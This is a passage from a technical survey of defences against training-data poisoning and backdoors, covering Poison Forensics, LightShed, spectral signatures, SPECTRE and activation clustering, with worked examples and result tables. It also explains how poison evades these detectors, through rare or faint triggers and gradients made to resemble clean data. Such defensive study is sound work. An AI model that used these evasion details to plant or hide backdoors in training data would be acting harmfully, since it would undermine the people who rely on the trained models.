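1. For each training sample *x*, compute the gradient ∇θ ℓ(F(*x*), NULL). Here F is the model, θ is the weights of its last layer, ℓ is the usual training loss, and NULL is an answer that gives every class the same probability. The gradient describes how the weights would have to change for the model to know nothing about *x*. Samples that taught the model similar things tend to have similar gradients.
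2. Split the samples into two clusters according to their gradients.
3. Make the model forget one cluster by training it a little further, so that it answers NULL for that cluster but keeps its answers for everything else. This approximates retraining without the cluster and is much cheaper.
4. Give the altered model F⁻ the misclassified input *x*ₐ, and compute its loss for the wrong answer *y*ₐ. If ℓ(F⁻(*x*ₐ), *y*ₐ) is no higher than before, the cluster is innocent and drops out of the search.

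The search then returns to step 2 with the remaining samples, and ends when it can't split or clear them any further. The test in step 4 works because forgetting clean data leaves poison as a larger share of what the model has learned, which makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. In the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the average loss for the wrong answer was 0.09 (about 91% confidence). It fell to 0.02 (about 98%) after the model forgot an innocent cluster, but rose to 6.91 (about 0.1%) after it forgot a poisoned one.

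Shan and colleagues ran 1,000 traces for each combination of attack and dataset:

| Attack | Type | Dataset | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Dirty-label backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| BadNets | Dirty-label backdoor | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Trojan | Dirty-label backdoor | VGGFace (faces) | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Physical backdoor (real eyeglasses) | Dirty-label backdoor | Wenger Face (faces) | 99.5% | 97.1% |
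| Bullseye Polytope | Clean-label, targeted | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Clean-label, targeted | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Witches' Brew | Clean-label, targeted | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew | Clean-label, targeted | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Malware backdoor | Clean-label backdoor | EMBER (software files) | 99.2% | 98.2% |

The dirty-label attacks all poisoned 10% of the training data. On CIFAR-10 that is 5,000 images, of which the search would find about 4,945. It would also wrongly flag about 25 of the 45,000 clean images, a false positive rate of less than 0.1%. High precision matters here because a false positive may lead to an accusation against whoever supplied the sample.

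A poisoning rate of 10% makes detection relatively easy. The clean-label attacks used fewer poisoned samples, which also lay closer to the clean ones, and the search needed more rounds. It averaged 10.7 rounds for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.2 for BadNets. But the detection rate for the clean-label attacks was only about two percentage points lower.

Shan and colleagues suspected that the poison they missed had done little harm. To check this for the physical backdoor, they removed the missed samples and repeated the attack. Its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned samples at random. This supports their explanation, but the dataset had only 762 images, so the missed poison amounted to about two images per trace. They also didn't test whether the attack still works when the missed samples are the only poison left,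 which a defender would want to know.

Poison Forensics did much better than existing detectors on the harder attacks. Spectral signatures, a test for outliers in the representations, found 15.1% of the poison in the malware backdoor, for example, with 2.1% precision. But Poison Forensics starts from an input known to activate the attack, which nobody has before the first failure, so the comparison isn't equal.

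The method still worked well when Shan and colleagues tried to evade it. In one test, they made the gradients of poisoned samples resemble those of clean ones. On the face dataset, this cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, but the detection rate only fell from 98.9% to 96.7%.

Unbalanced data may be a bigger problem. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that Poison Forensics performs worse when the training data is unbalanced. Most of the image datasets in the original tests are well balanced, but web data usually isn't, so the rates in the table are probably optimistic for it.

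### LightShed and the output of one public tool

If an attacker uses a public tool, the defender can run the same tool and learn to recognise its output. LightShed does this for Nightshade and Glaze, two programs that artists use to protect their pictures from AI companies that train on them without permission. Both add faint patterns to a picture. Nightshade's pattern makes an image generator associate a word with the wrong kind of object, so it might learn to draw cats when asked for dogs. Glaze's pattern makes it harder for the generator to learn the artist's style. Artists have good reasons to use these programs, but the altered pictures are poisoned data for someone training a model. According to the LightShed project's website, people have downloaded the two programs more than 8.8 million times in total.

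In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) generated their own poisoned examples with the public tools and trained a network to extract the added pattern from an altered picture. The network should extract almost nothing from a clean picture. LightShed then measures the extracted pattern's entropy, a measure of how varied its pixel values are, and flags the picture if the entropy exceeds a threshold.

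On Nightshade, Foerster and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.98%, or about one miss in 5,000, with no false positives. The true false positive rate could still be above zero, which matters for large datasets. For example, a test with no false alarms on 10,000 clean images would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.03%. At that upper limit, a dataset of five billion images would produce 1.5 million false alarms.

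Foerster and colleagues also say that LightShed generalises, so that a single model can recognise the output of different tools. Recognising several tools after training on all of them is much easier than recognising one it has never seen. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, provide some outside evidence on this. They left LightShed and its threshold unchanged, and laid 288 artificial patterns over one clean picture. The patterns combined six kinds of noise with masks of different shapes and strengths:

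| Noise laid over the picture | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| From Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100% |
| From Nightshade | 93.8% |
| Ordinary random noise | 77.1% |
| From Glaze | 50.0% |
| Random noise, enlarged twofold | 41.7% |
| Random noise, enlarged fourfold | 0% |

Martin and colleagues attribute the 0% to the enlarged noise being unlike anything in LightShed's training. The 77.1% for ordinary random noise may be just as important, because random noise isn't poison and LightShed may therefore also flag harmless grainy pictures.

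Martin and colleagues describe the Nightshade and Glaze rates as results for protected pictures, but the percentages correspond to counts out of 48, the number of overlays for each kind of noise. Many of the overlays were faint, and LightShed flagged only 30.6% of the faintest ones, so 50% probably understates how well it detects pictures straight from Glaze. They also write in one place that LightShed detects Glaze noise in nearly all cases, which contradicts their own table. The experiment is a reason to doubt that LightShed recognises poison in general, but it doesn't give a detection rate for a new tool, because none of the six kinds of noise came from a poisoning tool outside LightShed's training.

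### How far knowledge of one attack carries over

Blocklists are most useful when attackers reuse samples or a poisoned dataset gets copied into others. They would do little against Nightshade, since each artist alters different pictures. A detector trained on Nightshade's output can recognise pictures it hasn't seen before, but it may stop working on new pictures when the developers change the tool. The defender can then download the new version and retrain the detector. If an attacker keeps a tool private, the defender has only the samples that someone has caught, which may be too few to train on.

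Poison Forensics worked without adjustment on backdoors and targeted attacks, and on images and software files. But each search finds only the poison behind one observed failure. When Shan and colleagues put two triggers with the same target label into one input, the search found the poison for both, with precision and detection rates above 98.4%. They did not design the method to find an unrelated attack in the same training set, so the defender would have to wait for that attack to cause a failure of its own.

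Knowing who supplied the poison may be more useful than any fingerprint. If a defender traces poison to one contributor, they can inspect everything else that contributor supplied, which could include poison made in a completely different way. This requires records like CalTrain's. However, Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues point out that an attacker may have broken into an honest contributor's computer, and rejecting all of that contributor's data would then discard good samples along with the bad.

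## Spectral signatures on CIFAR-10

A defender who has never seen the poison can still look for images that are unusual for their class. Tran, Li and Mądry proposed an influential test for such images in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The test finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most and removes the images that lie farthest out along it. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the test as one component of its defence, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to program code.

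In a dirty-label attack, training strengthens the network's response to the trigger, so the representations of images that carry it move away from those of clean images in the target class. The test depends on this separation. Tran and colleagues found no detectable signal when they ran the same calculation on raw pixels. Simpler measurements of the representations, such as their length, only partly separated the poisoned images from the clean ones.

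### The algorithm

The defender needs the training data and an upper limit on the number of poisoned images per class. There are six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the images with one label, compute their representations R(*x*) in a chosen layer, and subtract the mean representation R̄.
3. Find the top singular vector *v*. This is the direction, written as a vector of length one, along which the centred representations have the greatest spread.
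4. Give each image the score *τ* = ((R(*x*) − R̄) · *v*)², which is its squared distance from the mean along *v*.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

Real representations can have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a class has ten images. Eight clean images form a small square around (2, 2), and two poisoned images lie at (8, 6) and (6, 8). The mean of all ten is (3, 3).

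The spread in a given direction is the average squared distance from the mean, measured along that direction. It is 4.8 horizontally, 4.8 vertically, 8.6 along the diagonal that rises to the right, and 1.0 along the other diagonal. No direction has a greater spread than the rising diagonal, so *v* is about (0.71, 0.71). An image at (*a*, *b*) then has a score of (*a* + *b* − 6)² / 2:

| Images | Representation | Score |
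|---|---|---|
| Two poisoned | (8, 6) and (6, 8) | 32 |
| One clean | (1, 1) | 8 |
| Two clean | (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 4.5 |
| Two clean | (1, 3) and (3, 1) | 2 |
| Two clean | (2, 3) and (3, 2) | 0.5 |
| One clean | (3, 3) | 0 |

A defender who correctly assumes that two images are poisoned removes three: the two poisoned ones and the clean one at (1, 1). The clean image lies on the opposite side of the mean from the poison, but it still scores highly because the formula squares the distance. The formula has to do this because *v* could just as well point the other way.

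### How far apart the poison has to be

The test works in the example because the poison causes most of the spread. Let *ε* be the poisoned share of the class, and *d* the distance between the mean of the clean representations and the mean of the poisoned ones. Mixing the two groups adds

*ε*(1 − *ε*)*d*²

to the spread along the line that joins their means. In the example, *ε* is 0.2 and *d*² is 50, so the poison adds 8.0 of the 8.6. With less poison, *ε* is smaller and *d* has to be larger to produce the same effect. Otherwise the natural variation among clean images determines *v*, and the scores say little about poison.

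Tran and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let *σ*² be an upper limit on the spread of each group, clean and poisoned, around its own mean in any direction. The test can separate the groups if

*d*² ≥ 6*σ*² / *ε*.

Under this condition there is a cut-off along *v* that fewer than a share *ε* of the clean images exceed, and that fewer than a share *ε* of the poisoned images fail to reach. The minimum distance is *σ*√(6/*ε*), which grows as poison becomes rarer:

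| Poisoned share of the class | Minimum distance between the means |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5*σ* |
| 10% | 7.7*σ* |
| 5% | 11.0*σ* |
| 1% | 24.5*σ* |
| 0.1% | 77.5*σ* |

An attacker who uses a hundredth as much poison therefore increases the required distance tenfold. The constant 6 applies to idealised distributions. For a finite set of images, Tran and colleagues prove a version that uses 10 instead and holds with a probability of at least 90%. They say they did not try to find the smallest constants that work.

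The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The ten-image example fails it, because *d*² would have to be 60, yet the scores separate the poison perfectly. The real attacks probably fail it too. In one, the poison was planes labelled as birds, and adding it moved the mean of the bird class by 6.2 units. In the paper's experiments, 250 poisoned images were too few for this trigger but 500 were enough. Assuming 500, alongside 5,000 clean birds, the means of the clean and poisoned images were about 68 units apart. Based on the singular values the paper reports, this is about 4*σ*, and the condition requires 8.1*σ*. A similar attack with cars labelled as cats comes to about 5.6*σ*. The scores still separated the poison clearly, so the theory explains why rare poison is harder to find but doesn't predict where the test stops working.

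### What the test caught

For the main experiments, Tran and colleagues took images from one CIFAR-10 class, marked them with a coloured pixel, an X or an L, and added them to another class under the wrong label. Each class has 5,000 clean images. They added 250 or 500 poisoned ones, which is about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. The network was a ResNet, a standard type of image classifier. The table shows five of the 18 triggers:

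| Target class | Poisoned images added | ASR before | Poisoned images left | ASR after | ASR on a network trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat, first trigger | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat, first trigger | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
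| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Cat, second trigger | 250 | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Cat, second trigger | 500 | 99.1% | 0 | 8.2% | 8.0% |

The last column is needed because even a network trained on clean data sometimes gives the target label by mistake. The 8% for the second cat trigger probably comes from ordinary confusion between similar animals.

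Across all 18 triggers, the test caught 97.4% of poisoned images at the lower poisoning rate (missing 116 of 4,500) and 99.8% at the higher one (missing 19 of 9,000). It missed none in 20 of the 36 runs. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most one percentage point above that of a network trained on clean data in every run but one, where it was 1.5 points above.

The misses were concentrated in attacks that the network had learned less well. At the lower rate, the six of 18 triggers with an ASR below 90% accounted for 113 of the 116 missed images. This fits the idea that training has to strengthen the trigger before the test can find it. It is also somewhat reassuring that the attacks that were hardest to detect were the least effective. The 57 images left in the bird class were too few to keep the backdoor working.

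Tran and colleagues repeated the 18 attacks at the higher rate on VGG, another type of image network, and the test missed 47 of the 9,000 poisoned images. They also merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets", because a class with more natural variation should hide poison better. The test still found every poisoned image labelled as a pet. When they labelled poisoned pets as automobiles instead, it missed at most six per run.

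These results are strong, but the test setup favored the method. The removal rule used the true amount of poison, and the researchers reported results for the layer where the method had removed the most poisoned images on average. Someone who didn't know which images were poisoned couldn't choose a layer that way. Choosing it that way is a mild form of an error Arp and colleagues describe, tuning a detector on the same data used to score it. It may have made little difference here, because the researchers report that the method also removed the backdoor when they applied it to many of the other late layers.

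NIPS (2018) accepted the paper and published its reviews, in which two of the four reviewers thought the experiments were too limited. One was still unconvinced after the authors' reply and wanted experiments on classes with clearly separate groups inside them, such as mammals that include bears, dogs and cats, and on attackers who know about the test and try to evade it. Merging cats and dogs only partly answers the first request, since the two look fairly alike.

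### The clean images it removes

The removal rule discards clean data even when it catches every poisoned image. If a class has 500 poisoned images and the defender knows this, the rule removes 750 images, so at least 250 of them are clean. That is at least 5% of the class's 5,000 clean images, and precision within the class is at most 67%.

Because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, the algorithm removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in all. At most 500 of those are poisoned, so the false positive rate is at least 14% and precision is at most 6.7%.

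Removing clean images did no visible harm on CIFAR-10. A network trained on clean data classified 92.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and the networks retrained after removal scored between 92.2% and 93.0%. But the rule removes the clean images that differ most from the rest of their class along *v*, which could include rare but legitimate examples. Losing these could do more harm in a smaller dataset, since CIFAR-10 has plenty of images in every class.

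### Guessing how much poison there is

The rule also depends on the number of poisoned images in a class, which a real defender seldom knows. Suppose a class contains 500 poisoned images but the defender assumes 100. The rule removes 150 images and leaves at least 350 poisoned ones, even if the scores rank every poisoned image first. To have any chance of removing them all, the defender has to assume at least 334. Assuming 1,000 is safer, but it removes at least 1,000 clean images from that class and 1,500 from each of the nine clean classes if the defender assumes the same number there.

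Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, made this objection and tested the method without giving it the amount of poison as an input. They added 1,000 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class, each with one pixel slightly changed, and tried six strengths of change. In a second set of tests, they took 1,000 images from each of three source classes. They had no principled way to set the threshold for spectral signatures, so they used one threshold for all classes, chosen so that the test flagged half of the clean images.

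They compared it with activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups and discards one, and with their own method, cluster impurity. The ranges cover the six strengths:

| Detector | Detection rate, one source class | False positive rate | Detection rate, three source classes | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 44–67% | 50% (fixed) | 39–59% | 50% (fixed) |
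| Activation clustering | 62–85% | 3.4–5.7% | 57–87% | 0.1–10% |
| Cluster impurity | 96–99% | 0.2–0.4% | 98–99.5% | 0.1–0.5% |

Flagging half the images at random would catch 50% of the poisoned ones on average. Spectral signatures did worse than that in eight of the twelve tests. After the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained the model, the backdoor still worked and accuracy on clean images had fallen slightly.

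These figures are poor because the poisoned images didn't have high scores, not because of a wrong guess about the amount of poison. A stricter threshold would have flagged fewer clean images but also fewer poisoned ones. The faintness of the pixel changes may have contributed. Using a single threshold for all ten classes may also have hurt the method, because Tran and colleagues rank images only within their own class. The large share of poison may have contributed too. In the tests with three source classes, it made up 3,000 of the 8,000 images in the target class, which moves the class mean so far towards the poisoned images that they no longer look like outliers.

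The comparison favoured the other two detectors in some ways. Xiang and colleagues told activation clustering which class was poisoned and which of its two groups to discard. But the attack suited their own method, cluster impurity, which blurs the images in each group and checks whether the network's predictions change. Blurring nearly erases a single altered pixel, so a large trigger that survives it would be a harder test. The results show that spectral signatures can fail badly on a faint trigger, but they don't establish how cluster impurity would rank on other attacks.

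### SPECTRE and the spread of clean data

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) explains why poisoned images can have low scores. The direction of greatest spread may reflect ordinary differences between clean images, such as their backgrounds, while poisoned images differ from clean ones in a direction where clean images hardly vary. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) had already pointed out that scores based on the direction of greatest spread do poorly on data like this.

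A small change to the ten-image example shows the problem. Suppose the first number varies much more. The clean images have a first number of −10, 0 or 10 and a second number of 1, 2 or 3, in every combination except (0, 2). The poisoned images lie at (−1, 7) and (1, 7), well above all the clean ones. The spread is 60.2 horizontally and only 4.6 vertically, so *v* is horizontal. Both poisoned images score 1, while six clean images score 100, so the rule removes three clean images and neither poisoned one.

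SPECTRE corrects for this by whitening the representations, or rescaling them so that the clean images have a spread of 1 in every direction. In the example, the clean images have a spread of 75 horizontally and 0.75 vertically around their own mean. After rescaling, the squared distance from that mean is about 33 for each poisoned image and at most 2.7 for a clean one.

But the defender doesn't know which images are clean, and using all ten to calculate the spread would weaken the correction. The two poisoned images raise the vertical spread from 0.75 to 4.6, so rescaling shrinks distances in the direction that reveals them. Their squared distance would then be about 3.5, compared with up to 2.5 for clean images. SPECTRE therefore uses robust covariance estimation, a way of calculating the spread that limits the influence of a minority of bad samples. It finds directions with more extreme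 values than a bell curve would produce, drops the samples responsible, and recalculates until the remaining data looks normal.

The accuracy guarantee for this step assumes that the clean representations follow a normal distribution, and it requires a sample size that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The representations in these tests had 4,096 dimensions, but there were only 5,000 clean images per class. SPECTRE therefore first reduces each representation to *k* dimensions, where *k* is at most about 100, and picks the *k* that makes outliers stand out most. Across the attacks, choosing *k* this way removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case, while fixing *k* at 20 removed 76.5% on average and none in the worst case.

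After whitening, SPECTRE gives each representation *h* a "quantum entropy" score:

*τ* = *h*ᵀ*Qh* / Tr(*Q*), where *Q* = exp(*α*(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1)).

Here Σ describes the spread of all the whitened data in each direction, ‖Σ‖ is the largest spread in any direction, I is the value of Σ when the spread is 1 in every direction, and Tr(*Q*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *Q*. The matrix *Q* gives more weight to directions with more spread than clean data should have. With *α* = 0, every direction counts equally, and the score is the squared length of *h* divided by *k*. As *α* grows, the score approaches the squared projection that Tran and colleagues use. Hayase and colleagues set *α* to 4 throughout. On one attack with 500 poisoned images, this removed all of them, whereas using only the top direction left 118.

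### How much SPECTRE improved detection

Hayase and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 and gave both methods the true number of poisoned images. Some of the attacks they used are harder to detect than the 2018 attacks. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned image carries one of three pixels, so the poisoned images don't all share a single feature. Another attack adds a faint wave pattern. The clean-label attack makes the altered images harder to recognise without the trigger.

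| Attack | Poisoned images | ASR without a defence | Removed by spectral signatures | ASR after | Removed by SPECTRE | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| Wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 97.6% | 493 | 0.4% |
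| Wave pattern | 250 | 96.1% | 2 | 96.8% | 249 | 0.1% |
| Clean-label | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | not measured | 250 | not measured |
| Clean-label | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | not measured | 125 | not measured |

In the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed only clean images, so the poison became a slightly larger share of the class. The backdoor's success rate was 21 points higher afterwards, though some of that rise may be chance because each figure comes from one training run.

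Whitening and the robust estimate of the data's spread both help SPECTRE find poison. In the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE found none without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the ordinary spread of all the data, and nearly all when it used the robust estimate.

Hayase and colleagues also tested spectral signatures, the 2018 method, on nine other pairs of source and target class. With a one-pixel trigger and 500 poisoned images, it removed between 195 and 491 of them, or 76% on average. With 125 poisoned images, the average was only 11%. Tran and colleagues had reported 99.8% with 500 poisoned images. Some of their triggers were larger than one pixel, which may explain part of the gap, but their figure still looks optimistic for simple dirty-label backdoors.

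SPECTRE removed at least 94% of the poison for every pair in the one-pixel attacks. It was much less reliable on the three-pixel attack. With 125 poisoned images, it removed fewer than half of them for five of the nine pairs. For dogs and cats it removed only one of the 125, and the ASR after retraining was 67%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined, after which no rescaling could separate them.

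SPECTRE also leaves part of Xiang and colleagues' objection unanswered. It correctly identified the poisoned class in every attack with an ASR above 33%, so the defender no longer has to remove images from all ten classes. But it still takes the poisoning rate as an input and removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images. In three pixel attacks, removing more images than there were poisoned ones hardly changed the share of poison removed. Overestimating the rate therefore mainly discards more clean images, while a guess that is far too low still leaves poison behind. However, that test varied only the number of images removed, and the assumed rate is also used in the robust estimate.

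## Activation clustering on digits, traffic signs and film reviews

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that splits each class into two groups and then checks whether either group as a whole is poisoned. The defender doesn't need a clean reference set. Spectral signatures, by contrast, score images one at a time and remove a set number of them.

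Chen and colleagues reasoned that a poisoned network labels an ordinary speed-limit sign as a speed limit because it has the features of a speed-limit sign, but gives a poisoned stop sign that label because it has the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. The two kinds of image should therefore have different representations, even though they get the same label.

### Splitting a class in two

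The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training sample through it and record the representation in the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Sort the representations by label.
4. Reduce each representation to ten numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components that vary independently of each other.
5. Split each class into two clusters with an algorithm called k-means.
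6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

Step 4 reduces the number of dimensions because near and far points look almost equally distant in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Keeping six or fourteen components worked about as well as keeping ten. On handwritten digits, adding representations from earlier layers made detection worse.

K-means starts with two centres and assigns each sample to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats both operations until the groups stop changing. Take the ten-image class from the previous section, with eight clean images in a square around (2, 2) and two poisoned ones at (8, 6) and (6, 8). Suppose the centres start on two of the clean images, (1, 1) and (3, 2):

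| Round | First centre | Second centre | Images nearer the first | Images nearer the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 4 clean | 4 clean, 2 poisoned |
| 2 | (1.25, 1.75) | (4.17, 3.83) | 7 clean | 1 clean, 2 poisoned |
| 3 | (1.86, 1.86) | (5.67, 5.67) | 8 clean | 2 poisoned |
| 4 | (2, 2) | (7, 7) | 8 clean | 2 poisoned |

Spectral signatures removed the clean image at (1, 1), but k-means keeps it because it is close to the other clean images. K-means also compares the images on all ten components, while the spectral score uses only one direction.

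### Three ways to decide whether a cluster is poison

K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. Without the two poisoned images, the same starting centres give two clusters of four clean images each. Chen and colleagues therefore tested three rules for telling poisoned classes from clean ones.

Exclusionary reclassification trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the samples in that cluster. Let *l* be the number of samples the network assigns to their own label, and *p* the number it assigns to the most common other label. The cluster counts as poison if *l*/*p* is below 1. For example, a network trained without the poisoned stop signs shouldn't learn to associate the trigger with speed limits, so it should classify most of them as stop signs. This rule sets no limit on the amount of poison, but it depends on the labels being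 wrong. A clean-label image still looks like its label, so it would probably pass. The rule also requires at least one more training run.

Comparing the clusters' sizes takes much less computation. The defender assumes that at most a certain percentage of a class is poisoned, and flags any cluster that makes up a smaller share of the class. This works only if clean classes split roughly in half and the poisoned examples form their own cluster.

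The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each sample, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the other cluster. Its score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and the score for the class is the average over all samples. A score near 1 means two compact clusters far apart, and a score near 0 means that they barely differ. The ten-image class scores 0.73, and the eight clean images alone score 0.26. Real classes score lower, and Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. If a class scores above it, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison, which assumes that less than half of the class is poisoned.

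### Results on the three datasets

Chen and colleagues tested dirty-label backdoors on MNIST, on LISA (traffic signs cut from video taken by a moving car) and on film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes:

| Dataset | Poisoned samples | Poisoned share of the class | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits with a marked corner, labelled as the next digit | 10% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
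| LISA | Stop signs with a sticky note, labelled as speed limits | 15% and 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Positive reviews with an added signature, labelled as negative | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy here is the share of all samples, clean and poisoned, that the method sorted correctly. It can mislead, since a detector that flags nothing is 90% accurate when 10% of the samples are poisoned. F1 is harder to inflate because it combines precision and detection rate:

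F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR).

Clustering the raw pixels of the MNIST images gave an accuracy of only 58.6% and an F1 of 15.8% at a 10% poisoning rate. At 33%, the F1 rose to 86.4%, so the network's representations matter more when poison is rarer.

The MNIST figures don't quite fit the stated poisoning rate. For images labelled 0, the paper gives an accuracy of 99.89% and an F1 of 99.83%. If 10% of these images are poisoned and the method misclassifies 0.11% of the whole set, F1 can't be higher than 99.45%. Both figures would fit a poisoning rate of about 33%, so they may come from a different run. The mismatch matters little if, as Chen and colleagues report, the results at 10%, 15% and 33% were nearly identical.

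A bigger limitation is that all these poisoning rates are high. On LISA, Chen and colleagues couldn't get the backdoor to work with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so there was no working backdoor to detect. The paper also reports no results for lower rates on the other datasets.

Clustering makes the result easier to check, because a person can look at a summary of each cluster instead of every sample. For images, the defender can average all the pictures in a cluster. For the reviews labelled negative, Chen and colleagues listed the main words in each cluster. The larger cluster had 4,798 reviews, and its main words included "bad" and "dull". The smaller had 479 reviews, and its main words were "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature.

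Once the defender has found the poisoned samples, they can correct the labels and continue training instead of starting again. With 33% of the MNIST data poisoned, this took 14 passes over the relabelled samples, compared with 80 passes over the whole dataset to retrain from scratch. For every digit, the error rate on a mix of clean and triggered images fell from more than 31% to at most 1.6%.

### Classes that are naturally mixed

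If a class contains several kinds of image, k-means could separate those kinds from each other instead of separating the poison from the clean images. Chen and colleagues tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and adding poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s. F1 was still 99.68%. It was 100% when they added poisoned stop signs and speed limit signs to the class of warning signs, which includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and many others.

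They suspect this works because the network has to learn to tell a 4 from the merged class, but nothing in training requires it to tell a 7 from an 8. The representations of 7s, 8s and 9s therefore stay fairly close together, while the poisoned digits stay close to clean digits of their original class. This is a good explanation for dirty-label attacks, and a plot of the representations supports it. It gives less reason to expect the method to catch clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images come from the target class itself.

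### How reliable the decision rules are

Chen and colleagues applied the three rules to ten classes from the three datasets, with and without poison:

| Measure | Range for poisoned classes | Range for clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification ratio, *l*/*p* | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315 |
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

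Reclassification separates the two groups easily, and Chen and colleagues recommend it. The size rule barely separates them, because the poisoned warning signs formed a cluster with 29% of their class and k-means split off 30% of the clean 4s. A defender who wanted to catch poison making up as much as 35% of a class would also have flagged those clean 4s.

The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlap. Chen and colleagues write that poisoned classes had "consistently higher" scores than the same classes without poison, but the warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without it. A threshold of 0.12 would have flagged none of the clean classes and missed two of the ten poisoned ones.

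Later defences use different rules. *FL-PBM* (2026), which screens data before many devices train a model together, accepts a split only if the silhouette score is above 0.9. None of Chen and colleagues' poisoned classes scored close to that, but *FL-PBM* uses different features and a different clustering method, so the scores aren't directly comparable. *SCRUB-FL* treats the smaller cluster in every class as suspicious, so it always flags some images from a clean class.

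### Too little poison to form a cluster

K-means tries to make the average squared distance between samples and their centres as small as possible. Splitting a class into shares *w* and 1 − *w*, with means a distance *D* apart, lowers that average by

*w*(1 − *w*)*D*².

In the ten-image example, separating the poison lowers the average by 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8.0, while the grouping from round 1 lowers it by only 3.1. The result changes if the clean images vary more. In the previous section's second example, the clean images had a first number of −10, 0 or 10, and the poison could not be detected from the spectral score. K-means would fail there too, because separating the poison lowers the average by 4.0, but splitting off the three clean images at −10 lowers it by 43.

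The same formula gives a rough estimate of how rare poison can be. If the clean representations follow a bell curve with spread *σ*² in their widest direction, cutting them through the middle lowers the average by about 0.64*σ*². A poisoned share *ε* at distance *d* is then likely to get its own cluster only if

*ε*(1 − *ε*)*d*² > 0.64*σ*².

The poison has to be about 2.7*σ* away when it makes up 10% of the class, 8*σ* at 1% and 25*σ* at 0.1%. This distance grows at about the same rate as in the condition for spectral signatures, since both methods pick out whatever causes the most spread. The estimate ignores any rescaling in step 4, which can change the result. ICA usually gives all its components the same spread, which may be one reason Chen and colleagues found it worked better than keeping the directions of greatest spread.

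*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2024) tests activation clustering on MNIST with a wide range of poisoning rates. It uses the size rule, with the threshold set on clean data to target a false positive rate of 5%. The table also gives the AUC, which measures how well a method ranks poisoned samples above clean ones across all thresholds. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

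| Poisoned share of the class | Detection rate, dirty-label | AUC | Detection rate, clean-label | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0% | 0.56 | – | – |
| 5% | 10% | 0.63 | – | – |
| 9.6% | 40% | 0.76 | 0% | 0.53 |
| 13.4% | 79% | 0.96 | 0% | 0.61 |
| 18.6% | 99% | 1.00 | 38% | 0.75 |
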